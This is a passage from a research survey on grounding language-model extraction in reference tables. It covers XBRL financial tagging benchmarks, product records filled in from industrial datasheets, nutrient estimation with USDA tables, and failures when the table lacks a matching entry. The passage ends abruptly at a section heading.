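In the real report, where the figure is in a sentence, the search ranked the right concept second. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, still wrongly chose the concept for all cash, restricted or not. For the $31 million, it chose RestrictedCashAndCashEquivalentsCurrent. The benchmark counts this as an error too, because the company had used a more general tag for restricted cash. The paper defends the company's tag, arguing that the paragraph describes restricted cash as a whole. But the sentence clearly puts the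 $31 million in current assets, so the model's answer looks at least as reasonable. Some of the errors in the results below are probably disagreements of this kind.

### What lookup achieved

The benchmark scores the two halves of the task separately. Here are eight of the thirteen language models, none of which had any training on the task:

| Model | Finding numbers: precision | Finding numbers: recall | Finding numbers: F1 | Linking: accuracy |
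|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9% | 84.3% | 69.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 49.8% | 54.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 46.7% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.3% | 33.0% | 39.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.9% | 18.0% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.6% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 11.0% |
| Fino1-8B, a finance model | 34.3% | 12.9% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.1% |

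Most linking failures happen in the search. The right concept was among the 200 candidates for only 32.7% of numbers, so DeepSeek-V3's 18.9% implies that it chose correctly for about 58% of those numbers.

The search did much worse on tables, which contain more than 90% of the numbers, than on sentences. The right concept made the list 65% of the time when the query included the whole sentence, but only 30% of the time when it included the whole table row. A simpler query that took the 50 characters on either side of the number worked just as well for sentences but found the right concept for less than 1% of table cells, where those characters may contain nothing but other numbers.

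A further test is hard to reconcile with these results. The researchers gave the models lists that always included the right concept, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose only from 18.9% to 21.4%. If it kept its earlier correct answers, it identified fewer than 4% of the concepts that the search had missed. Either those concepts are also extremely hard to recognise, or the two tests differed in some other way.

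The researchers compared the whole approach with asking for the numbers, types and tags in a single prompt. With lookup, DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 13.6% for answers in which all three parts were right, GPT-4o had 10.3% and Fino1-8B had 2.0%. With the single prompt, all three models scored zero.

The paper presents the second condition as a choice from the full taxonomy, but the prompt contains only two sample tags and an instruction to rely on "internal understanding" of the rest, so the condition tests memory. An exact zero is suspicious even for a memory test. US-GAAP tags are readable names, which models recall much better than arbitrary numbers, so GPT-4o should get us-gaap:Assets right occasionally. A mismatch in output format or scoring probably contributed, so the zero exaggerates how much lookup helps.

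A better comparison is with SECBERT, a small language model for financial text, which the researchers trained on ten other annual reports and tested without lookup. It reached a micro-averaged F1 of 17.8%, ahead of DeepSeek-V3's 11.6% with lookup. On the macro average, where rare concepts count as much as common ones, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher, with 6.6% to SECBERT's 2.0%. Ten reports are apparently enough for SECBERT to learn the tags that every company uses, but it can't learn concepts that don't appear in them, and the lookup system has the advantage on those.

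### Why finding a number is easier than linking it

To find a number, a model only has to copy it and choose one of five types. In *FinTagging 800/200 Split*, a sample of the benchmark's data, 89% of the numbers are money, so a model that always chose that type would get the type right about nine times in ten. The models differ mainly in how many numbers they find. Qwen3-32B was usually right about the numbers it reported, but it missed more than 80% of those it should have found.

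Linking requires the model to identify what the number means, and neither the cell nor the table provides enough information alone. In *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that an average table in their financial data contains about 21 tagged numbers, each of which needs its own concept. A query made from the table's text fits all of them about equally well.

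They also showed that the search engine wasn't the problem. The right concept always appeared in the top ten when they searched with its name and definition. This is an easy test, since the query contains the answer, but it confirms that a good description of the number would be enough to find the tag. When they searched with the raw table context, the right concept was in the top 200 for 75% of numbers but in the top ten for only 24%.

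Their remedy is to have a language model write several possible interpretations of the number. For each one, the model fills in attributes such as the kind of concept, its scope and the time period, and leaves blank whatever the table doesn't support. Software searches for each interpretation and merges the lists, and the language model then checks the candidates attribute by attribute. This put the right concept first for 18.5% of numbers, up from 4.1% when searching with the raw context, but still far below the 95.5% for searching with the concept's own name and definition.

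Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *XBRLTagRec* on an easier version of the task, which provides training data, uses only sentences and has 2,794 possible tags. They trained a small model to write the definition of the right tag. An embedding search then finds the ten closest real definitions, and GPT-3.5 compares them over several rounds. This system's first choice was right 86.2% of the time. An earlier system that also writes a definition but takes the closest match reached 83.5%. So the training probably accounts for most of the accuracy, and having a second model choose from the list added less than three points.

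The models in the FinTagging test are also fairly old. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on English, French and Greek reports from 90 companies. These reports use the taxonomy for IFRS, the international accounting standards. In one task, the models saw marked numbers from three reports and chose which of four concepts the numbers shared. Eight of the fifteen models were right 97.3% to 99.4% of the time.

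The other task reversed the question by giving the models the concept and asking them to select every number that expressed it, typically about 8 out of 41. The same eight models missed at least one number in 27% to 42% of the groups where they had recognised the concept. For example, a model might select this year's revenue and skip last year's.

Current models seem to choose easily from a short list of reasonably distinct concepts. (The standard options left out items that add up to the same total as the right answer, which are among the easiest to confuse.) Getting the right concept onto a short list is harder. Finding numbers is the easier half of tagging, but models still don't reliably find all of them.

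### Can models check tags that companies have already filed?

The companies' own tags are an imperfect reference. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites earlier research that found missing items, wrong amounts and wrong signs in XBRL filings. If a model could use the taxonomy to spot such errors, it could clean up the filings and the benchmarks that depend on them.

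Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinAuditing*, tested this on 1,102 cases from real filings. The errors come from the Data Quality Committee, an industry body that publishes automated checks for XBRL. An average case has about 34,000 tokens of filing data, and the prompts tell the model to check it against the US-GAAP taxonomy. Thirteen models attempted three tasks:

| Task | Best model | Result |
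|---|---|---|
| Name the wrongly used tags | DeepSeek-V3 | At least one found in 12.4% of cases, with up to 20 guesses |
| Say which of three structural errors links two given concepts | GPT-4o | 91.8% correct |
| Give the reported value and the value it should have been | Fin-o1-14B | 13.9% correct |

As with linking, the models did well when they chose from a few options and badly when they had to search. But some of the low scores reflect formatting errors. About 71% of Fin-o1-14B's answers to the third task weren't in the required format, and roughly half of the rest were right. The test limited outputs to 512 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length before answering.

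Ordinary software had already found every error in the benchmark, so results on it also can't show that language models are needed for this job. A model would be more useful for errors that break no rule, such as a valid tag that doesn't fit the sentence, but the benchmark contains none.

Tools may make the third task more manageable. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave newer models tools to look up facts, follow calculations and query the taxonomy, and paired each filing with the taxonomy release it refers to. On 67 similar cases, the best system got 54.7% right. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored from 15.9% to 46.8%, depending on the agent framework (the software that runs the model and its tools). The study did not test the models without tools, so the improvement over the earlier benchmark could also come from stronger models or different cases.

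### Filling in product records from datasheets

An Asset Administration Shell is a standard digital record of an industrial product or other asset. *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model* (2026) describes it as a single authoritative source of information about an asset throughout its life. The record consists of submodels for different kinds of information. One holds technical data such as rated voltage and operating temperature, and each property usually has a definition, a data type and a unit.

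Manufacturers can often generate these records from their own databases. For older products, or products from another company, someone has to read the datasheet and type in the values. A language model could do this, but it would have to follow each manufacturer's conventions, such as whether a field is called "ArticleNumber" or "OrderCode".

Groß and Heidrich (2026), in *AAS-RAIL*, tested whether a model does better when it can consult records the same manufacturer has already completed. The test set was 200 datasheets from four manufacturers, and the reference was another 40 with completed records, ten per manufacturer.

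Before the test, a language model compared each of the 40 datasheets with its finished record and wrote short guidance for every property. The guidance covers the evidence for the value, where to look for it, how to format it and what not to confuse it with. It also includes whether the value is in the datasheet word for word, has to be inferred, conflicts with the datasheet or appears only in the record. For the property "Designation 1" with the value "MCB" (miniature circuit breaker), the guidance is to use the abbreviation at the start of the product header, keep the capitals and ignore the article number.

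For each new datasheet, software retrieves one piece of guidance per property. It prioritizes products from the same manufacturer, then those in a similar category of ECLASS (an industrial classification system), then those with similar datasheets. The baseline used the same prompt and a fixed set of examples, but no retrieved guidance.

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 20B | 44.2% | 67.4% |
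| Gemma 4 26B | 49.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 50.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 41.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.6% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.6% | 79.3% |
| Average | 51.8% | 71.7% |

The guidance improved every model by at least 16 percentage points. It mattered more than the choice of model, since eight of the nine models did better with it than the best model did without it. With the guidance, GPT-oss 20B, which can run on a single desktop machine, beat an unaided Gemini 3.5 Flash by almost eight points. Companies that don't want to send confidential product data to an outside provider could therefore benefit from using the smaller model.

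Across all properties, the guidance turned 22.4% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.0% from right to wrong. Another 52.2% were right either way, and 23.5% were wrong either way. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes the 22.4% as a share of the previously wrong answers. The guidance corrected about half of the wrong answers and made about 4% of the right ones wrong.

Groß and Heidrich then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Qwen 3.6 35B:

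| What the prompt adds to the fixed examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.2% |
| The value from a similar product, with no written guidance | 62.6% |
| Written guidance from a random product with the same property name | 70.1% |
| Written guidance from a similar product | 73.8% |

Written guidance adds 11.2 points more than an example value alone. Choosing a similar product instead of a random one adds only 3.7 points, but this probably understates the benefit of using the same manufacturer. Property names differ between manufacturers, so a random product with the same property name will often come from the same manufacturer anyway.

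### Are the models reading the datasheet or copying a sibling product?

Groß and Heidrich searched the text of the datasheets for each value in the manufacturer's record to see how many of the answers were there. They found the value for only 56.2% of properties, even counting accidental matches, and found both the property's name and its value for just 13.4%.

Without guidance, the models got 54.2% of properties right, which is below that figure, so all of those values could in principle have come from the text. With guidance, they got 74.6% right, so for at least 18.4% of properties, or about a quarter of their right answers, they gave the right value even though the search couldn't find it in the datasheet. (These totals differ slightly from the averages above, which give each product equal weight.)

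Some of these have innocent explanations. A text search misses a value if the record rounds it, words it differently or gives it in a different unit, and the guidance includes rules for such conversions. A model can also infer some properties from others. But the model could instead take the value from the earlier record. If every circuit breaker in a range has the same maximum temperature, the record for one gives the answer for the rest.

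Comparing example values with written guidance doesn't rule out copying. An example value shows the model what format to use, but for closely related products it may also be the answer, so either could explain the 12.4-point gain from example values. Written guidance seems less open to copying because it describes a procedure, but it also quotes the evidence from the earlier datasheet, which often includes the earlier value. The guidance for "Designation 1" contains the letters "MCB", which a model could return for any miniature circuit breaker without looking at the header. Groß and Heidrich warn that near-duplicate products may have inflated the benefit.

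If a whole product range shares a property, copying the value saves work and gives a correct record, but the value is still unsupported. If one product is different and its datasheet doesn't mention the property, the model will probably fill in the usual value, and a reviewer who has only the datasheet can't catch the mistake.

The test also used constrained decoding, which forced the model to give exactly one value for every property, even when the information was missing. Even with guidance, about a quarter of the fields got a wrong value. Letting the model skip fields might not help much. In a companion study, *Quality Metrics for LLM-Generated Asset Administration Shells* (Groß, Zentgraf and Heidrich, 2026), the output format let models leave properties out, but GPT-4o-mini still supplied a value for 96.8% of them.

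Finally, the scoring compares each answer with the manufacturer's record, not with the datasheet. Numbers must be within 1%, and other values count as correct if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.88. That threshold comes from the companion study, which chose it because the resulting scores best tracked deliberate damage to the prompts and models. No expert checked whether it separates right values from wrong ones. A lenient threshold would raise the scores with and without guidance, so it doesn't explain the gain. But guidance written from a company's records teaches the model to write values the way that company does, and some of the gain must come from this. Matching the company's style makes the records more useful, but it isn't evidence that the model reads datasheets better.

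Two more analyses of the same data would settle much of this. The first would report the gain separately for properties whose value is in the datasheet. The second would score a program that copies each value from the most similar earlier record without reading the datasheet. Until then, the safest interpretation is that earlier records bring the output much closer to what the manufacturer would have written, but may improve extraction itself considerably less. The method also doesn't help with a manufacturer that has no earlier records.

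### Permitted labels and conventions

The financial and industrial systems both retrieve something before the model answers, but they use it differently:

| | Financial tagging | Product records |
|---|---|---|
| The document provides | The number | The value, in many cases |
| The reference provides | A list of permitted labels | Guidance and examples from earlier records |
| Can software check the output against the reference? | Yes, a tag is either in the taxonomy or not | No, a new product can have a new value |
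| Main remaining risk | A real tag that is wrong for the number | A plausible value that the datasheet doesn't support |

The models tested on product records were given the name of every property and only had to fill in the values, while the models in the FinTagging test had to find the label among thousands. The much higher scores for product records therefore don't mean that conventions work better than a list of labels.

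Financial tagging could use both. Research on FiNER, a smaller benchmark with 139 tags, already comes close. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) puts all 139 tags in the prompt, so no search is needed. *Combee* (2026) describes a system that builds up written advice, such as which tag to use for rent when the sentence doesn't specify the type of lease. With 246 pieces of advice, it reached 76.0% accuracy on FiNER.

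For the full taxonomy, the company's own earlier reports would be an obvious source of such advice, since companies presumably tag most items the same way every year. Earlier reports might have resolved the restricted cash example, where the company's choice of tag was hard to predict from the sentence. But the system would also learn the company's mistakes, and a benchmark that treats the company's tags as correct would give it credit for repeating them.

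## What if the number itself has to come from the table?

In financial tagging, the document provides the number and the table provides its label. For other fields, the number has to come from the table. For example, the clinical note mentions 200 g of boiled lentils, and the table provides the value for their iron content.

The work divides into three parts. The language model identifies each food and its amount, the table supplies the nutrient content per 100 g, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Coburn, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Open-KNEAD*, use this calculation for a meal, where $m_i$ is the weight of food $i$ in grams and $n_i$ is the nutrient content per 100 g in the matching row:

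$$\text{total} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{100}\, n_i$$

Gouda, Sala-Climent and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *FoodScribe*, processing 3,807 meal descriptions in 2.5 hours. Carbon accounting uses the same arithmetic, with an emission factor (the greenhouse gas released per unit of a material) in place of the nutrient value. *Carbon Footprint Accounting Driven by Large Language Models and Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) reports smaller errors with retrieval than with other methods in five industries, including aluminium and lithium batteries.

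### One meal, worked through

Suppose the patient eats the 200 g of boiled lentils with three cups of iceberg lettuce. The lettuce needs an extra lookup, because the table lists nutrients by weight and the note gives cups. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes standard portion weights in its Food and Nutrient Database for Dietary Studies (FNDDS). Lian (2026), in *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*, gives the FNDDS weight for a cup of iceberg lettuce as 55 g, so three cups weigh 165 g. FoodData Central, the USDA's public collection of food composition tables, has per-100 g values for both foods:

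| Food | Weight | Iron per 100 g | Iron in the meal | Protein per 100 g | Protein in the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils, boiled, without salt | 200 g | 3.33 mg | 6.66 mg | 9.02 g | 18.0 g |
| Lettuce, iceberg, raw | 165 g | 0.41 mg | 0.68 mg | 0.90 g | 1.5 g |
| Total | 365 g | | 7.34 mg | | 19.5 g |

A system can get two things wrong for each food: the row and the weight. The two errors multiply:

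$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{estimated weight}}{\text{true weight}} \times \frac{\text{value in the chosen row}}{\text{value in the right row}}$$

Raw lentils contain much less water than boiled ones, so their row has 6.51 mg of iron and 24.63 g of protein per 100 g. For the lentils alone, the possible mistakes look like this:

| Row used | Weight used | Iron | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
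| Boiled (correct) | 200 g (correct) | 6.66 mg | 18.0 g |
| Raw | 200 g | 13.02 mg | 49.3 g |
| Boiled | 300 g | 9.99 mg | 27.1 g |
| Raw | 300 g | 19.53 mg | 73.9 g |
| Raw | 100 g | 6.51 mg | 24.6 g |

In the last line, the row and the weight are both wrong, but the iron is within 3% of the correct figure because the errors nearly cancel. Someone who checked only the iron total would conclude that the system worked, even though the protein is 37% too high.

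This kind of cancellation also seems to happen in practice. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, O'Hara, Kent and colleagues (2025) showed ChatGPT-4 photographs of 38 meals, each in three portion sizes, without giving it a table. It estimated average weights of 431 g, 426 g and 530 g for the small, medium and large portions, which actually averaged 408 g, 581 g and 798 g. Overall, its weights were about 22% too low, but its energy estimate was off by only 0.1%. It must have given the food too much energy per gram, or estimated the energy without using its own weights. Its estimates agreed poorly with the true values for 10 of the 16 nutrients.

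A wrong match can also change the weight, because each food has its own portion weights. Lian describes a photograph of a quarter cup of chocolate drink powder that could be any of three FNDDS entries. A quarter cup weighs 44.0 g as cocoa powder, 36.4 g as milk beverage powder and 19.2 g as malted milk powder. If the software picks the wrong powder, it also gets the wrong weight, even though the model read "a quarter cup" correctly.

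### What models do without a table

A model has to remember far more numbers for nutrition than people usually ask it for. FNDDS covers 65 nutrients and other food components, including individual fatty acids. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NUTRIMLLM*, asked models for all 65, using studio photographs of standard portions and phone photographs of everyday meals. They counted how often a model gave no number and how often it gave an implausible one. These are the rates of missing answers for the studio photographs:

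| Model | Energy, protein, carbohydrate and fat | Nutrients with more missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 10% | Under 15% for nearly all nutrients |
| Gemini 3 | Under 10% | 30–35% for some fatty acids |
| GPT-5 | Under 10% | 60–70% for some fatty acids |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, open-weight | About 40% | 50–80% for vitamins and minerals |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, small and open-weight | Over 55% | 75–100% for most vitamins and minerals |

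The pattern resembles the one for identifiers. Calorie and protein figures are common on the web, while full nutrient profiles are mostly found in databases. The three proprietary models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Implausible values were less common than missing ones, but a value counted as implausible only if it exceeded the 99.5th percentile of the true values for that nutrient. An answer that gave boiled lentils the iron content of raw ones, or zero iron, would presumably pass.

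Yan and colleagues count a missing answer as a failure because a clinician can't act on it. That makes sense for a model working alone, but in a system with a table, a missing answer is much better than an implausible one because software can look up the missing value.

Recipes are easier than photographs because the text lists the ingredients and amounts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CGU-ILALab at FoodBench-QA 2026*, estimated nutrients per 100 g for recipes in a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same data. An answer counts as correct if it falls within the tolerance that EU rules allow for food labels. The simplest method was a statistical formula that predicts nutrients from the words in the recipe, fitted to 11,609 examples. They compared it with asking a language model directly, and with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct the formula's estimate:

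| Method | Sugars | Protein | Fat | Saturated fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula | 50.3% | 64.6% | 40.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, direct | 41.5% | 60.2% | 41.4% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 55.4% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, correcting the formula | 55.5% | 67.8% | 52.1% | 58.4% |

Gemini's results were almost the same whether it corrected the formula's estimate or started from scratch, so the formula added very little. The formula did beat Gemma on three of the four nutrients, and it takes a thousandth of a second per recipe.

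None of these methods looks anything up, although the task seems ideal for it. Ingredients such as "peppers, sweet, green, raw" and "spices, coriander seed" are worded like USDA table rows, so an exact search might find most of them. The remaining work would be converting teaspoons and cups to grams.

One of the task's sample answers also shows why software should copy the unit along with the number. It gives the salt in 180 ml of pineapple juice as 3.78, with no unit. If that meant grams, the juice would be more than half as salty as seawater, so the figure is probably milligrams of sodium.

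### Who should do the multiplication?

A system can retrieve the right row and still leave the arithmetic to the model. *Nutri-ATLAS* (Kallakuri, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a nutrition assistant that runs on a robot. Software finds USDA entries for each food in a meal description and puts their per-100 g values into the prompt. The language model then predicts the meal's total carbohydrate, protein, fat and energy.

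They tested nine compressed versions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on NutriBench v2, a set of 15,617 meal descriptions from 24 countries. All nine used the same retrieval method:

| Version | Carbohydrate | Protein | Fat | Energy | Average energy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, about 3 GB | 24.6% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 25.5% | 567 kcal |
| Largest, about 6 GB | 54.0% | 78.6% | 67.9% | 51.2% | 126 kcal |

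The percentages are the share of answers within the benchmark's tolerance. The table and search method were the same, so the difference must come from the model's work, which includes identifying the foods, working out the amounts and calculating the totals. We can't tell from the study how much each step contributes. But code would calculate the totals perfectly with very little computation, and an average error of 567 kcal is roughly the energy in a meal.

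Kallakuri and colleagues didn't run the models without retrieval, so their results don't show how much the table helped.

### Does lookup help with photographs?

The best-known attempt to link meal photographs to a table is DietAI24 (2025), from Emory University. According to Lian, GPT-4 Vision chooses an FNDDS food code and a standard portion such as "1 cup", and software reads the weight from the table. The average error in food weight was 45.1 g on 1,000 photographs from Nutrition5k, a collection of weighed dishes from a US cafeteria. Emory's sponsored article in SaportaReport, a local news site, describes an app called NutriCamp that appears to use the same method. The article reports 63% less error on average for food weight and four nutritional measures. The app's table covers 5,624 foods and drinks.

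Coburn and colleagues argue that this advantage has disappeared as models have improved. They rebuilt DietAI24's procedure with newer open-weight models, because OpenAI no longer offers the original one, and compared several methods on meals from three countries. With a version of Google's Gemma, the average energy errors were:

| Method | US meals | Australian meals | Chinese meals |
|---|---|---|---|
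| Ask for the meal's total directly | 122 kcal | 164 kcal | 155 kcal |
| List the foods first, no table | 112 kcal | 163 kcal | 165 kcal |
| List the foods, then choose table rows | 111 kcal | 187 kcal | 184 kcal |
| DietAI24 procedure, rebuilt | 165 kcal | 251 kcal | 225 kcal |

Listing the foods first helped with US meals, but adding the table made almost no further difference. For Australian and Chinese meals, the table made the estimates worse. Coburn and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that FNDDS describes American versions of foods.

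The rebuilt DietAI24 did worst in every comparison, and its weight error on US meals was 124 g, nearly three times the published figure. The two tests used different models and slightly different sets of photographs, so the poor results may reflect the rebuild more than the original system.

Their own system, Open-KNEAD, gave better weight estimates than asking the model directly in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. It's hard to credit the table for this, because the system adds up the model's own estimate of each food's weight. The improvement probably comes mostly from breaking the meal into parts.

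Neither a photograph nor a nutrient table shows how much the food weighs. When Lian gave Qwen3-VL-32B the true ingredient names for US cafeteria dishes, its average weight error was 64.4 g, compared with 60.3 g from the photograph alone. In another study that Lian cites, an ingredient list cut ChatGPT-5's energy error from 123 to 53 kcal. The two results are compatible because knowing the ingredients mostly helps with estimating energy per gram, not weight.

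Some ingredients also aren't visible in photographs. Open-KNEAD can prompt the model for the fats and sugars a dish usually contains and look those up too. For one Chinese meal, adding cooking oil raised the estimate from 378 to 706 kcal, and the true figure was 727. Across all the Chinese meals, this step cut the average error from 169 to 139 kcal. On US meals, it raised the error from 110 to 210 kcal, so the system uses it only for cuisines where hidden oil is common. The added oil is strictly an unsupported value because nothing in the picture shows it. A record should therefore label it as an assumption, even though it makes the total more accurate on average for Chinese meals.

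Coburn and colleagues tested only weight, energy, protein, carbohydrate and fat, which are the values models already give most accurately without lookup, so their experiments don't settle whether lookup is obsolete. Lookup should help more with iron or individual fatty acids, for which models often can't provide a value.

### Training the nutrient values into the model

Yan and colleagues take the opposite approach and teach the model the values. They started from a decade of US dietary surveys, in which every reported food already has a complete FNDDS profile, and used image generators to make pictures of the foods. They then fine-tuned five open-weight models on the resulting 1.1 million or so examples, each with an image, a description and 65 values.

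The trained models answer almost every question. For a small 4-billion-parameter model, the typical share of unusable answers on studio photographs fell from about 80% to 5%. The largest trained model also had lower average errors on photographs than the three proprietary models:

| Model | Studio photographs | Phone photographs | Food name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B before training | 133% | 109% | 103% |
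| Qwen3-VL-30B after training | 110% | 91% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 118% | 95% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 | 126% | 96% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 138% | 103% | 75% |

The score divides each error by the average of the estimate and the true value, with a penalty for missing answers. In its usual form it runs from 0% to 200%, and an estimate of three times the true value scores 100%. It penalizes even small errors heavily when a food doesn't contain a nutrient, since any estimate above zero gets the maximum. Even so, estimates that score around 100% are much less accurate than a clinician would need.

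The last column is the fairest test of memory, because the model is given the name of a food from FNDDS and must return its row. A program that looked up the name would have 0% error, because the answers are the table's own values. The trained model had 59% error, although its training labels came from the same database and probably included many of the same foods. As with fine-tuning on identifiers, training improved the model's recall but didn't make it as reliable as the table.

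Training does have practical advantages, because the model needs no separate search step and can run on a phone without sending anyone's meals to a server. Yan and colleagues also want to avoid relying on an external database and a network connection. But 5,624 foods with 65 values each come to about 366,000 numbers, which would easily fit on a phone. The researchers acknowledge that developers could add retrieval to a trained model, but they did not test it. Comparing the same model with FNDDS lookup, with training and with both would show whether training still helps once the table is available.

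### Checking where a number came from

A trained model can return 6.5 mg of iron for a plate of lentils, but nobody can tell from that number whether it used the right food or the right amount. A lookup system can store the table row and the weight with the result. In the earlier example of two cancelling errors, the record would be "lentils, raw, 100 g", and anyone who knew what the patient ate could see both mistakes.

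It also makes corrections easier, because software can recalculate everything that depends on the changed field. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, had 30 people fix errors in meal records in two ways. They first searched the database and edited the fields themselves. Then they described the correction in words, or chose from suggestions, and the AI updated the food, portion and nutrients together. The second method took an average of 251 seconds, compared with 318 for the first, and led to smaller energy errors. Everyone used the manual method first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Participants already knew what was in the meals, so the study didn't test whether people would notice a wrong row by themselves.

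Tracing a value to a table is less useful when the table has gaps or errors. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, cite an evaluation that found one major USDA table only about 70% complete, on average, for 40 essential nutrients. They also cite entries in a Spanish database with more than 100 g of fatty acids per 100 g of food. If a row has no iron value, software has to report the iron total as incomplete, because treating the blank as zero would make the patient's diet look lower in iron than it is.

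Izzard and colleagues use a language model to fill such gaps before anyone queries the table. They ask the model for each value repeatedly and take the median, then check the row for contradictions, such as a nutrient whose parts don't add up to its total. If a serious contradiction remains, the system searches the web for evidence. On 30 ingredients, the checks and searches cut the median error in nutrient values from 31.9% to 10.1%, at a cost of about $1 per ingredient. A 10% error would still carry through to every meal that uses the row, so the table should mark which values came from a model.

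## What happens when the table has no right entry?

A lentil row with no iron value is one of four gaps that a lookup system can run into. All of them leave the model without something it needs, but they do harm at different stages:

| Gap | Example | Where it does harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry for the thing | A syndrome the table doesn't list | Choosing, because every candidate is wrong | A real code for something else |
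| An entry without synonyms or a definition | "IMF", when the row only lists "intramuscular fat" | Retrieval, because the right row may not reach the list | A wrong code, or a false report that no entry exists |
| An entry with empty attributes | Boiled lentils with no iron value | Copying the value from the row | A number from the model's memory, or a zero |
| No earlier records from this source | A manufacturer's first datasheet | Building the prompt | Another company's conventions |

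Sparse annotation predicts failure well when a model answers from memory, but it isn't on the list because a retriever can find a row even if nobody has ever used it.

Missing entries are common even in very large tables. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* looked for 189 concepts in SNOMED CT and found no suitable entry for 35 of them (18.5%). *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses* left 39 of 827 terms (4.7%) unmapped, but its terms described symptoms and diagnoses linked to adverse drug events, which are closer to what SNOMED CT is for.

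The adverse drug event study also shows that a failed search is poor evidence of a missing entry. Software matched 522 of the terms and found no match for 305. One human mapper then found an exact equivalent for 231 of those 305, and a second mapper found one for 181. Differences in wording are a likely cause of the software's misses. In *OntologyAligner* (2026), accuracy was almost perfect for phrases that matched an entry's wording exactly, but 58% for phrases that shared no words with the entry.

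### How a blank becomes a wrong code

An embedding search returns a full list of candidates even if nothing in the table is relevant. The prompt can make this worse by requiring the model to choose one. When Hier and colleagues tested lookup on phenotype terms, their prompt told the model to "Pick the best one from the above matches" and return a name and an HPO identifier, with no option to reject all the candidates.

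Missing entries did little damage in the test because an expert had already removed malformed terms such as "legs and arms". In practice, the model would receive that phrase with 20 candidates and probably return some abnormality of the limbs. Without a table, a model might have reported the term as unknown, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did, or invented a code that a membership check would catch. With lookup, the model instead returns a code that is wrong but valid, so the check doesn't catch it.

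Retrieved text seems to make models less likely to decline to answer, even when the prompt allows them to. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models general-knowledge questions with and without retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%).

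Some of that drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. To separate these cases from the rest, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether each set of passages held enough information for a definite answer. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. When the information was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

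Joren and colleagues advise against blocking the answer whenever the context is insufficient, because the models got 35% to 62% of these questions right anyway, by using what they already knew or by guessing well. They instead combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's confidence, and had the model decline to answer when the combined score was low. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%.

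The objection to refusing when the table lacks the right row is much weaker for identifiers. GPT-4o could correctly recall only about 9% of HPO codes, so refusing loses few correct answers.

After fine-tuning on examples where the answer was "I don't know", Mistral's model declined more often but gave fewer correct answers. The fine-tuned models still answered wrongly more often than they declined.

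The question itself can also mislead the model. Asking which HPO entry matches "legs and arms" implies that one does, just as a required temperature field implies that someone took the patient's temperature. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes how false premises affected a question-answering system built on Llama 3.1 8B. The system answers from memory if its confidence is high. Otherwise it searches trusted sources, then the open web, and returns an apology if it finds no support.

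When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system retrieved reports of his 2022 win and treated them as confirmation of a second. When asked who held a post during a particular period, it sometimes inferred the answer from nearby parts of a biography. These mistakes are much like nearest-neighbour errors, where a system uses evidence about something similar when the right evidence doesn't exist.

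A judge model preferred the unaided Llama's answer 65 times in 650 questions, and false premises contributed to about 14 of those losses. The number of such failures could be higher, because the count leaves out cases where both answers accepted the premise. Haque and colleagues propose checking whether a question is answerable before searching, but they didn't test this. In extraction, the equivalent would be checking whether "legs and arms" is a finding before looking it up.

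### Adding "none of these"

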